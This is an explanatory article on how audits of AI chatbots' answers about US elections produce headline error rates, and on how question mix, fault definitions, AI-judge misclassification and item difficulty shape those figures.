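# Why single accuracy figures mislead about AI reliability on civic information

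## How an audit of election answers produces a percentage

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about how to vote. Since early 2024, journalists, research institutes and advocacy groups have audited these answers by putting a fixed set of questions to AI systems and scoring the responses against a reference. An audit yields many numbers, but the public usually hears only the headline error rate, the percentage of wrong answers for which the audit becomes known. For US elections in 2026, audits gave figures of 0%, 13.9%, 29% and 90%. That range is little help to a voter deciding whether to trust a chatbot about a registration deadline.

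Civic information here means the facts a person needs to vote: how to register and by what date, which identification to bring, where the polling place is, how to request and return a mail ballot, and which candidates are running. In the United States these facts differ by state, often by county or precinct, and many change from one election to the next. On Election Day 2026, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. No election office publishes a correct answer to that last kind of question, so a percentage of right answers can cover only part of what people ask.

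### The AI Democracy Projects test of January 2024

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran one of the earliest public audits of AI answers about elections. In January 2024, it brought together more than 40 people for a one-day workshop. They were state and local election officials from both parties, journalists, and researchers who work on AI or on voting. The organisers published the method, the responses and the ratings, so readers can trace the audit from question to headline. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes the procedure.

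The workshop tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. All five date from 2023 and are many generations behind the systems of late 2026, so their scores don't describe current models. The organisers used developer interfaces to reach the models, and Meta and Google objected that the public uses different products.

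The organisers wanted factual questions without tricks. They took many from local election offices' pages on common questions and misconceptions, and others from recent local controversies. They tied the questions to places that the experts in the room knew. The questions covered the weeks before an election, election day, and the counting and certification that follow. The experts also wrote their own questions. Seven teams each began by asking where to vote in a particular zip code, two questions dealt with the voting rights of people with felony convictions, and the rest each covered a different topic.

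An item is one question together with its answer key, which gives the reference answer, its official source, and the dates between which it is true. A run is one submission of an item to a system, and the same item can get different answers on different runs. The workshop's teams rated 27 questions, but the software failed to load the Llama 2 and Gemini responses to one of them, which left 26 for the analysis. With one run for each of the five models, that made 26 × 5 = 130 responses.

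Nobody had written answer keys for these questions in advance, so they were not yet items in the strict sense. The teams worked out the correct answers as they went, using the officials' knowledge and web searches, often with one member acting as fact-checker. This was slow because a single response could contain a deadline, a phone number, two links and a summary of a statute, all of which needed checking. Each team got through two to five questions in its session.

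Nine teams of two to six people voted, by voice or by raising a hand, on whether each response was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. The organisers defined an inaccurate response as one that "provides misleading or untrue information". An incomplete response did not meaningfully respond, or left out enough important information that it could mislead. The definition of harm included interference with a person's access to their rights. Teams struggled most with bias, and their comments show that they interpreted the definition in many different ways. The models' names were on screen throughout, so a product's reputation may have swayed some votes.

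A response counted as inaccurate only if more than half of the team voted that way, so one vote out of two or two out of four was not enough. Under this rule, the teams rated half of the responses inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. The categories overlap because many of the harm ratings came from factual errors that could mislead a voter about eligibility or deadlines.

Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, gave the share of inaccurate responses more exactly as 51%, which works out to 66 of 130. They also reported that 63% were inaccurate under a stricter standard, which counts a response as inaccurate if at least one expert called it that. Both figures come from the same votes on the same answers, so the 12-percentage-point difference comes only from the threshold.

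The average is also close to the inaccuracy rate of only one of the five models, Claude. The teams rated nearly half of Claude's responses inaccurate, compared with 19% of GPT-4's (five out of 26) and more than 60% each for Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

Each question accounted for five of the 130 responses, or nearly four percentage points, so a single question could noticeably change the result. When a team asked how to register to vote in Nevada, all five responses were inaccurate. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, and Llama 2 mentioned same-day registration but got the required documents wrong. By contrast, every reviewer accepted all five responses to a question from someone worried that the 2020 election had been stolen. If the organisers had replaced the Nevada question with one that every model answered well,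 the count of inaccurate responses would have fallen from 66 to 61 and the rate from 51% to 47%.

The zip-code questions had even more weight, because seven of the 26 questions were versions of the same request. Gemini tended to produce long lists of addresses, and the teams rated six of its seven responses inaccurate. GPT-4's responses linked to official resources without listing any polling places, and the teams accepted them as accurate. More than a quarter of the test therefore favoured a model that referred voters to other sources, which may explain part of GPT-4's lead.

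The organisers wrote in Proof News that the questions were not a representative sample of what voters ask, and that there may be no feasible way to draw one. Headlines had little room for these limits. PBS ran its story under a title that called chatbot information on US elections inaccurate and misleading. Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* said in one line that half of the responses were inaccurate, and credited the ratings to the researchers, although officials and other experts had voted on them.

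### Four audits from 2026

Chatbots improved a great deal after that workshop, and those audited later could usually search the web before answering. Four organisations published US audits before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

The States United Democracy Center, which works on the conduct of elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI, the summary that Google places above its search results. Its report *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, in autumn 2025 and the following winter. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) compared six models' responses with full answers they had written beforehand. They did this work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online manipulation and extremism. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim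 results from a much larger collection by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), which took the wording of its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

The fourth audit came from Forum AI, a company that tunes AI models to grade answers as a panel of experts would. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of answers about news in general, and Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the share of factual errors on the election questions alone.

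| Audit | Date | Systems | Questions | What counts as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Standard questions on registration, election dates, polling places, mail ballots, candidates and counting, mostly for three states; 402 responses | Any verifiable claim that is wrong when checked against official state sites | 0% |
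| de la Fuente and colleagues, for ISD | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | 15 questions for each of ten states, in English, one run each | A false statement, an outdated rule, or an omission that could trip up a voter | 6% inaccurate, 6% outdated, 16% incomplete; 29% with any fault |
| Gardner, for IFPG | October 2026 sample | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products | Voting-logistics questions, from a set that also covers candidates in 63 races | A stated fact that is outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
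| Forum AI | Results reported May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Election questions, from a set of 3,136 news prompts | A factual error; in the wider count, also political bias or poor sources | About 36% with a factual error; 90% failing on some criterion |

No two rows share a set of questions, a list of systems or a definition of a fault, so the percentages in the last column can't be ranked against each other. Using similar definitions closes some of the gap. ISD's 29% includes 16 points for responses that gave a correct core answer but left out something a voter could need. Its inaccurate and outdated responses together come to 12%. IFPG's 13.9% also counts outdated or inaccurate answers, so it should be compared with ISD's 12%. These two figures may be close partly by chance, since the questions, months and systems all differed.

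The 0% error rate from States United needs similar care. In its first round, 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, and States United interprets the fall to zero as real progress. Progress is likely, but States United first asked the systems three basic questions in six states, then a longer list of questions in only three of those states. Google also changed its product during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 responses were just lists of links, with no sentences that could be wrong.

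By contrast, de la Fuente and colleagues at ISD picked their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were before the courts, and they warn against treating the results as a national estimate. Eight of the 15 questions for each state covered that state's own procedures or recent and expected changes. Such a test should find more errors than one built from questions that every state answers on its website's front page.

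Each organisation also had several percentages it could give the press. States United (2026) stressed in its press release that the platforms sent voters to official state websites less than half the time, a much less reassuring figure than 0%. In TIME, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) rounded ISD's 29% up to nearly a third, and the summary above the article described those answers as incomplete or outdated. Forum AI's announcement opened with the 90% and also reported factual errors in about 30% of responses across all topics.

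### The weighted average inside the figure

A short piece of algebra explains how two competent audits can disagree this much. Sort the responses in an audit into types, for instance registration, identification, polling places and mail ballots. Let N be the total number of responses, nᵢ the number of type i, and cᵢ the number of those that count as correct. Overall accuracy A is the sum of all the cᵢ divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by nᵢ turns this into

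A = Σ wᵢaᵢ

where wᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of type i in the test and aᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ is the accuracy on that type. In words: overall accuracy is the sum, over types of question, of each type's share times its accuracy. The shares add up to one, so the error rate is the same sum with 1 − aᵢ in place of aᵢ. Nothing here is an assumption about AI. The formula only rearranges the counting, and it holds for every audit, good or bad.

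It also holds for any score that each response either meets or misses. States United's figures on referrals make a clean example. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its responses about the nearest polling location and in 33.6% of its responses to everything else. The overall figure was 39.4%, which means that polling-location questions made up about 11% of the set:

0.106 × 88.2% + 0.894 × 33.6% ≈ 39.4%

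If half of the questions had been about polling locations, ChatGPT's overall figure would have been 60.9%, and "less than half the time" would have become "most of the time", with no change in how it answers either kind of question. An auditor can get any total between the lowest and highest of the separate rates by changing the mix of questions.

IFPG's results suggest that factual error rates also vary by question type. Gardner reports that 13.9% of voting-logistics answers were outdated or inaccurate, while 5.1% of answers to all questions, including those on candidates' backgrounds and likely winners, had a clear factual error. "Outdated or inaccurate" and "clear factual error" are defined differently, so the mix of questions may not explain the whole gap.

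An overall error rate can combine different chatbots as well as different topics. Forum AI found at least one factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's responses, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Its overall figure of about 30% is the plain average of these four rates, 29.5%. That average weights the chatbots equally, but people don't use all four equally. Someone who used only ChatGPT would have encountered errors at less than a third of the overall rate, while someone who used only Grok would have encountered them at nearly one and a half times that rate.

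The mix of states also affects the percentage. In ISD's test, 82% of the English responses about Pennsylvania were accurate and complete, against 52% for Ohio. An audit of those two states alone would report 67% if its questions were split evenly between them, 76% if four-fifths were about Pennsylvania, and 58% if four-fifths were about Ohio. ISD used the same number of questions for each of its ten states, so Utah counts as much as Texas in the overall figure.

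The identity also gives a way to compare two audits. Write A′, w′ᵢ and a′ᵢ for the second one. The difference between the two totals splits into two sums:

A − A′ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)a′ᵢ

The sum on the left measures differences in accuracy within each question type, with the mix of questions held fixed. The sum on the right measures the effect of asking a different mix. When an organisation publishes only its total, readers cannot calculate either sum, so they cannot tell whether chatbots got better between two audits or the later audit used easier questions. A system can improve on every type of question and still score lower overall if the later audit has more of the hard types.

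Researchers who test chatbots on other subjects have had the same problem. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described a study that asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 same-day news questions in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but the researchers wrote that the aggregate scores obscured three important patterns, one of them regional.

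An auditor's choices therefore affect the percentage in two ways. The choice of questions, states, languages and systems sets the shares. The accuracies depend on how hard the questions are, how recently the rules behind them changed, and how much the answer key demands. They also depend on how many raters must object before an answer counts as wrong, and on whether a refusal or a link to an official website counts as right, wrong or not at all. If each item is run only once, chance shifts the accuracies further. After scoring, the organisation chooses which of its percentages to put in the press release.

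## What counts as a wrong answer

An auditor has to decide which responses to count as wrong. Some are clearly wrong, as when Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, one day late. More often, a chatbot explains mail voting correctly but leaves out the deadline for the ballot to arrive, or gives a rule that was true two years ago. The same responses can have an error rate near zero or near 90%, depending on how the auditor treats such answers.

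### The codes in ISD's test

ISD's audit gives a separate figure for each kind of fault, so readers can regroup the faults themselves. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials, then wrote 15 questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", for each of ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. They put each question to the six developers' free default models in a fresh conversation with web search on, which produced 900 responses in English.

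The reference answers included the basic fact and any deadlines, procedures, exceptions and upcoming changes in the law that a voter would need. An AI model compared each response with the reference answer and flagged possible problems, and then seven analysts assigned the codes by hand.

| Code | What the analysts put there | Share of English responses |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | A current, correct answer that covers what the question asks | 71% |
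| Incomplete | The core answer is right, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected | 16% |
| Outdated | Dates from an earlier election, or a rule that has since changed, given as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | A statement that contradicts the reference, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

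The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. If only the last code counts as wrong, chatbots get 6% of election answers wrong, or 94% right. Adding the outdated answers raises the error rate to 12%, the share that ISD says could seriously mislead a voter. Adding the incomplete answers as well raises it to 29%, the figure the press reported.

The grouping also affects how the models compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave complete and accurate answers at almost the same rate, 63% and 64%. But about 30 of DeepSeek's 150 English answers, a fifth, were outdated. All six models together gave only about 54 such answers, so the other five averaged roughly 3%. That is a reason for anyone who cares most about outdated information to treat DeepSeek very differently from Sonnet, but the 29% rule doesn't show it.

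Whether an answer counts as complete depends on what the answer key requires. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number. Voters are supposed to fill it in, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, in English and Spanish, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about mail voting, and only nine of those 36 responses mentioned the four digits. An answer key that required the digits in every answer about mail voting would fail the other 27, but one that required them only when the voter asks would not fail any of the 27 for leaving them out.

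### Accurate lists with names missing

States United scored accuracy and completeness separately, so the 0% from its second round covers only false claims. It marked responses incomplete if they did not sufficiently answer the question, for instance by leaving out a declared candidate. A list that names seven of nine candidates for governor therefore counts as accurate, because all seven are running.

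ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor had no factual errors, but 88.9% of them were incomplete. Their error rate is therefore 0% if only false statements count as errors and 88.9% if omissions also count. Fewer of ChatGPT's lists were incomplete for less prominent offices, at 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google AI's written summaries for governor were incomplete 44.4% of the time. In Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and filing was still open, every written list from either product left someone out.

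These percentages come from small numbers. They are consistent with incomplete lists in 16 of 18 responses for governor, 5 of 14 for attorney general and 4 of 14 for secretary of state. ChatGPT gave about 160 responses in the round, so counting those 25 incomplete lists as wrong would raise its overall error rate from 0% to about 16%, even if every other answer was complete.

ISD's analysts might not have failed these lists. They call an answer incomplete only if a voter who follows it could run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot. Someone who has never heard of two minor candidates can still cast a valid vote, but may miss the candidate they would have preferred. The two audits therefore define "incomplete" differently, and one organisation's figure can't substitute for the other's.

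### Failing an answer on any one of several criteria

Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers covers more than factual errors. Its benchmark, NewsBench, graded 12,542 responses on factual accuracy, neutrality and the quality of the sources cited, and an election answer failed if it fell short on any of the three. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without one. Grok's factual error rate on election questions was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

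The 90% includes failures on sources, which a reader could mistake for wrong answers. Forum AI found that Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. That is a poor source for the question, but a response that cites it can still be correct in every sentence.

How quickly an any-fault rule raises the total depends on whether the faults fall on the same answers. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of answers that fail each criterion. If the criteria are independent, meaning that failing one makes an answer neither more nor less likely to fail another, the share that fails at least one is

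1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The product is the chance of passing all three. If no answer has more than one fault, the total is the sum of the shares. If the faults overlap as much as possible, the total equals the largest share.

Forum AI, for example, found that across all topics, about 30% of responses had a factual error, almost 25% failed on neutrality, and about 15% cited a state-controlled foreign outlet.

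| How the three faults fall | Calculation | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping as much as possible | the largest of the three | 30% |
| Independently | 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85 | 55% |
| Never on the same answer | 30% + 25% + 15% | 70% |

None of these reaches 90%. Either the election answers were slanted or badly sourced much more often than answers in general, or Forum AI also counted other source problems. More than 45% of all responses cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank. Forum AI writes that such citations are not automatically a problem, but counting them as a fourth criterion, independent of the others, would raise the 55% to 75%. The announcement doesn't give separate election figures for neutrality and sources, so readers can't tell which accounts for most of the 90%.

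If an answer counts as wrong when it fails any criterion, adding criteria can raise the share of wrong answers but never lower it. With ten independent criteria, each passed by 80% of answers, 89% of answers (1 − 0.8¹⁰) fail at least one.

Figures from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, show that factual errors and bad citations overlap. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, put the figures to Lawrence Norden, one of the people behind the study. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, a third had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. If the two faults were independent, 56% of responses would have at least one of them, and if they never occurred together, 67% would. The reported 50% means that about one response in six had both, so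 roughly half of the responses with a factual error also had a bad citation. This estimate is rough because the published fractions are round.

The Brennan Center's testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories rather than asking how to vote. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, so the failure rate is 0% if the test is whether the chatbot rejects the false claim. But the chatbots also gave broken links, and Norden told Hendrix that many of these led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. An auditor has to decide whether to count those links as chatbot errors.

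### When the scorer makes mistakes

This section has so far assumed that the scorer applies each rule perfectly. Forum AI used AI models as judges because there were more than 12,000 responses, too many for experts to read. According to *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Forum AI's staff interviewed experts at length and turned their reasoning into criteria, which the experts then tried out on real responses. When experts using the same criteria reached different conclusions, the staff revised the criteria. The staff then calibrated the AI judges, using both the experts' ratings and the reasons behind them, until the judges agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time.

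The other 14% can shift the error rate up or down. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. To use it here, treat a wrong answer as the disease. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong answers that the judge marks wrong. Specificity is the share of truly right answers that the judge passes. The judge's observed error rate then has two parts, the errors it catches and its false alarms:

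observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction can be large. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, and the correction lowered the figure to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without the virus.

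Suppose that Forum AI's judges had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86 each. An observed error rate of 30% would then become

(0.30 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.86 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.72 ≈ 22%

Of 1,000 answers, 222 would be wrong, and the judge would flag 191 of them. It would also flag 109 of the 778 right answers, so more than a third of the 300 reported errors would be false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI judges and shows that raw scores overstate the accuracy of weak systems and understate that of strong ones. A judge that correctly identifies 86% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones would report a 14% error rate for a chatbot that never made a mistake. If a chatbot were wrong 5% of the time, the judge would report about 18%, and three-quarters of those reported errors would be false alarms, a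 share that rises as chatbots improve.

However, an agreement rate blends sensitivity and specificity, in proportions that depend on how many of the checked answers were wrong. Forum AI's results show that its factual check can't have had a specificity of 0.86 on every chatbot. A judge with that specificity would be expected to flag at least 14% of responses, but Forum AI's judges found errors in only about 9% of ChatGPT's. The formula would give ChatGPT a true error rate of −7%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible value like this means the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data.

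The agreement rate alone limits how far the true error rate can be from the observed one. If the judges disagreed with the experts on 14% of responses, each disagreement was either a false alarm or a missed error. With an observed error rate of 30%, the true rate could be as low as 16%, if all were false alarms, or as high as 44%, if all were misses. The 22% in the worked example comes from 11 percentage points of false alarms and 3 of misses. With 3 points of false alarms and 11 of misses, the true rate would be 38%, and agreement would still be 86%.

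The same reasoning applies to Forum AI's ranking of the chatbots. Suppose the judges agreed with the experts 86% of the time on each chatbot's responses. ChatGPT's true error rate would then be at most 23% and Claude's at least 27%, so ChatGPT would still rank ahead of Claude. It might not rank ahead of Gemini, whose true error rate could be as low as 11% even though the observed rate was 25%.

To replace these limits with an estimate, an auditor needs a sample of responses that both humans and the AI judge have scored, and has to count the judge's false alarms and misses separately. In one case that Lee and colleagues worked through, the judge recognised 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with an unlimited number of test responses, it took about 200 human-scored responses to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points.

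The correction is also unreliable when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then close to zero. When this denominator is 0.72, a one-point change in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 1.4 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the denominator for an AI judge that graded answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, where a one-point change becomes about 11 points. Fiedler also found a case in which applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate one look worse, with high statistical confidence. An auditor who compares chatbots therefore needs human-scored responses from each of them.

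Human scorers also make mistakes and disagree about borderline cases, so the result of the AI Democracy Projects workshop changed with the number of raters who had to object. At ISD, analysts independently rescored 300 responses to check consistency, but de la Fuente and colleagues do not report how often the two scores matched. For a separate set of leading questions based on false claims, they used an AI model to score the responses and checked 5% of its scores by hand. They put the model's accuracy between 92% and 100%.

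### Strict scoring and severity grades

The argument for strict scoring is that an incomplete answer can harm a voter. Someone who reads a clear, correct explanation of mail voting cannot tell that the deadline is missing, and a ballot that arrives late may not count. ISD found answers that gave no deadline although the user had asked about voting procedures. Others failed to tell a voter without the required identification that they could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have confirmed the voter's eligibility. If an error rate leaves out such answers, people will trust the AI more than they should.

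A strict rule puts very different faults under one label, and an "incomplete" answer can do more harm than an "inaccurate" one. De la Fuente and colleagues write that some incomplete answers omitted only arguably useful details, while others could have affected someone's ability to vote. Inaccurate answers varied just as much. Some models wrongly suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. Other errors concerned points that the question had not raised.

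Strict grading rules also favor longer answers, which are less likely to omit something on the reference list, though a voter may find it harder to spot the deadline in them. A Google spokesperson raised a related objection after a test of how chatbots and AI search summaries handle foreign propaganda, telling NPR that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but a pass-or-fail score gives no credit for useful context or links.

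One alternative is to grade each response. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study covering 15 countries, experts scored chatbot texts from 1 to 5 on factuality, neutrality, balance and tone. Another is to weight ISD's existing codes. If an incomplete answer counts as a quarter of an error, and an outdated or inaccurate one as a whole error, ISD's English result is 12% + 0.25 × 16% = 16%. If an incomplete answer counts as half an error, the result is 20%. The choice of weight is a judgment about how much worse it is to mislead a voter than to leave something out, and people can reasonably differ about that.

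Grading answers on a scale is also harder for scorers. De la Fuente and colleagues expected analysts to vary more on the middle categories than on clear factual errors, and most categories on a five-point scale are middle ones. An auditor can reduce this problem by grading each answer on whether a voter who followed it could lose their vote, would lose time, or would be unaffected. ISD's definition of an incomplete answer includes a test of this kind, but its analysts had no matching test for outdated and inaccurate answers, so the 12% combines errors on the point the voter asked about with errors on side matters.

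## How question difficulty changes the score: item response theory

Two audits that correctly apply the same scoring rule can still report different error rates for the same chatbot if one uses harder questions. For example, the date of a general election is the same across the United States, but registration rules vary by state, and none of the five chatbots in the January 2024 workshop got Nevada's right. The percentage of right answers depends on both the chatbot and the questions, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

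When an exam board writes a new edition of a test, candidates who sit a harder edition would get lower scores for the same knowledge. Many boards therefore use item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the older practice of measuring people by their total scores. Total scores work when everyone answers the same questions, but less well, and sometimes not at all, when people answer different ones.

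### The Rasch model and two audits

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system answers an item correctly, θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so the formula can subtract one from the other. When they are equal, P is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system has an even chance of answering it correctly. "Ability" here means only how well a system does on items of this kind, so a chatbot with a good search tool can have higher ability than a more intelligent chatbot without one.

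The odds of a right answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In this model, the odds equal exp(θ − b), so one extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard.

Suppose that an audit contains easy items with a difficulty of −1 and hard items with a difficulty of 2. A system of ability 1 answers 88% of the easy items correctly and 27% of the hard ones. If 80% of the items are easy, its expected score is

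0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 27% ≈ 76%

If 80% are hard, the same system gets

0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 27% ≈ 39%

A stronger system, of ability 2, does better on both kinds of item and therefore in both audits.

| System | Easy items (b = −1) | Hard items (b = 2) | Audit with 80% easy items | Audit with 80% hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 88% | 27% | 76% | 39% |
| Ability 2 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 59% |

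Suppose one organisation tests the weaker system with mostly easy items and gets 76%, while another tests the stronger system with mostly hard items and gets 59%. A reader who compares the two figures would choose the weaker chatbot. The score would also fall by 17 points if a company improved its chatbot from ability 1 to ability 2 while the auditor switched from the mostly easy items to the mostly hard ones.

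That 17-point difference, like the difference between any two audits, can be split into the effect of accuracy and the effect of question mix. Higher accuracy gives the stronger system a 10-point advantage, but the 27 points that the weaker system gains from its easier mix outweigh it.

Difficulty also affects the size of the gap between two systems' scores. The two systems are 10 points apart on the mostly easy audit and 20 points apart on the mostly hard one, although their abilities haven't changed. Both score close to 100% on easy items, so the stronger system can't score much higher than the weaker one. A headline that two chatbots are "about equally accurate" may therefore only reflect easy questions.

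### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that items differ in difficulty and in nothing else. In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a version with a second number for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol, a, is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. When a is 1 for every item, the formula is the Rasch model again. Three items of the same difficulty show the effect:

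| Discrimination | Correct, one unit below the difficulty | Correct, one unit above the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |

An election question discriminates poorly when good and bad systems answer it correctly at similar rates. This might happen because its wording is ambiguous, or because the answer depends on which of several county web pages a search happens to return.

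The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with higher discrimination, meaning those that better separate strong systems from weak ones. When items differ in discrimination, two systems with the same number of right answers can therefore have different estimated abilities. For example, a test might have ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. A system that answers only the high-discrimination items correctly scores 50%, as does one that answers only the low-discrimination items correctly, but the best-fitting ability is about 0.9 for the first system and −0.9 for the second.

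Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a related statistical model to the results of more than 3,000 language models on five standard benchmarks. When they ranked the language models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% moved by more than ten places. Their statistical model includes a third number for each question, the chance that a weak system guesses the right answer. This number is necessary for multiple-choice tests. In an election audit, it would matter mainly for yes-or-no questions such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and less if the answer key also requires deadlines and exceptions.

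When stronger systems do worse on an item than weaker ones, that is a reason to suspect the answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for wrong keys. They collected 114 language models' answers to 20,986 benchmark items and fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very able model would match the key and once assuming that it never would. They then ranked the items by how much better the second version fitted. GPT-5.4, after comparing several strong models' verdicts, labeled the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. Election auditors could use the same check to find keys that give last year's deadline, since those keys would repeatedly mark up-to-date chatbots wrong.

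### Estimating abilities and difficulties

People cannot reliably judge how difficult an item is for a language model by reading it. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated item difficulty in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, then compared the estimates with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The strongest was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in a set of mathematics problems. In the same set, the correlation between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. An auditor who reads election questions and sorts them into "easy" and "hard" may therefore be sorting them by what is hard for people rather than for models.

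Estimation starts with a table that has one row per system and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. ISD's English test would give six rows and 150 columns. The auditor must choose the scoring rule first, because an item can be easy under one rule and hard under another.

The next step is to find the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. The model gives a probability of P to each right answer and 1 − P to each wrong one, and the product over all cells is called the likelihood. (Multiplying assumes that systems of equal ability don't make the same mistakes together, which chatbots that share sources may well do.)

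For example, a system might get one easy item (b = −1) right and one hard item (b = 2) wrong. The probability of that result would be 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.48 if the system's ability were 2, and 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 if it were 1. The probability is highest, at 0.67, when ability is 0.5, so that is the system's estimated ability.

In a real audit the question difficulties are unknown too, so a program has to estimate them together with the test-takers' abilities. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) describe one way to do this in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. The program starts with rough guesses, then holds the item parameters fixed while it finds the best abilities, and holds the abilities fixed while it finds the best item parameters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Chen and colleagues describe a more widely accepted method,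 which treats the test-takers as a sample from a population and estimates how ability is distributed in that population.

A system with a perfect record has no best-fitting ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. Fitting the model to States United's second round, where the error rate was 0%, would therefore show only that both systems were well above the level of the questions. Analysts can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

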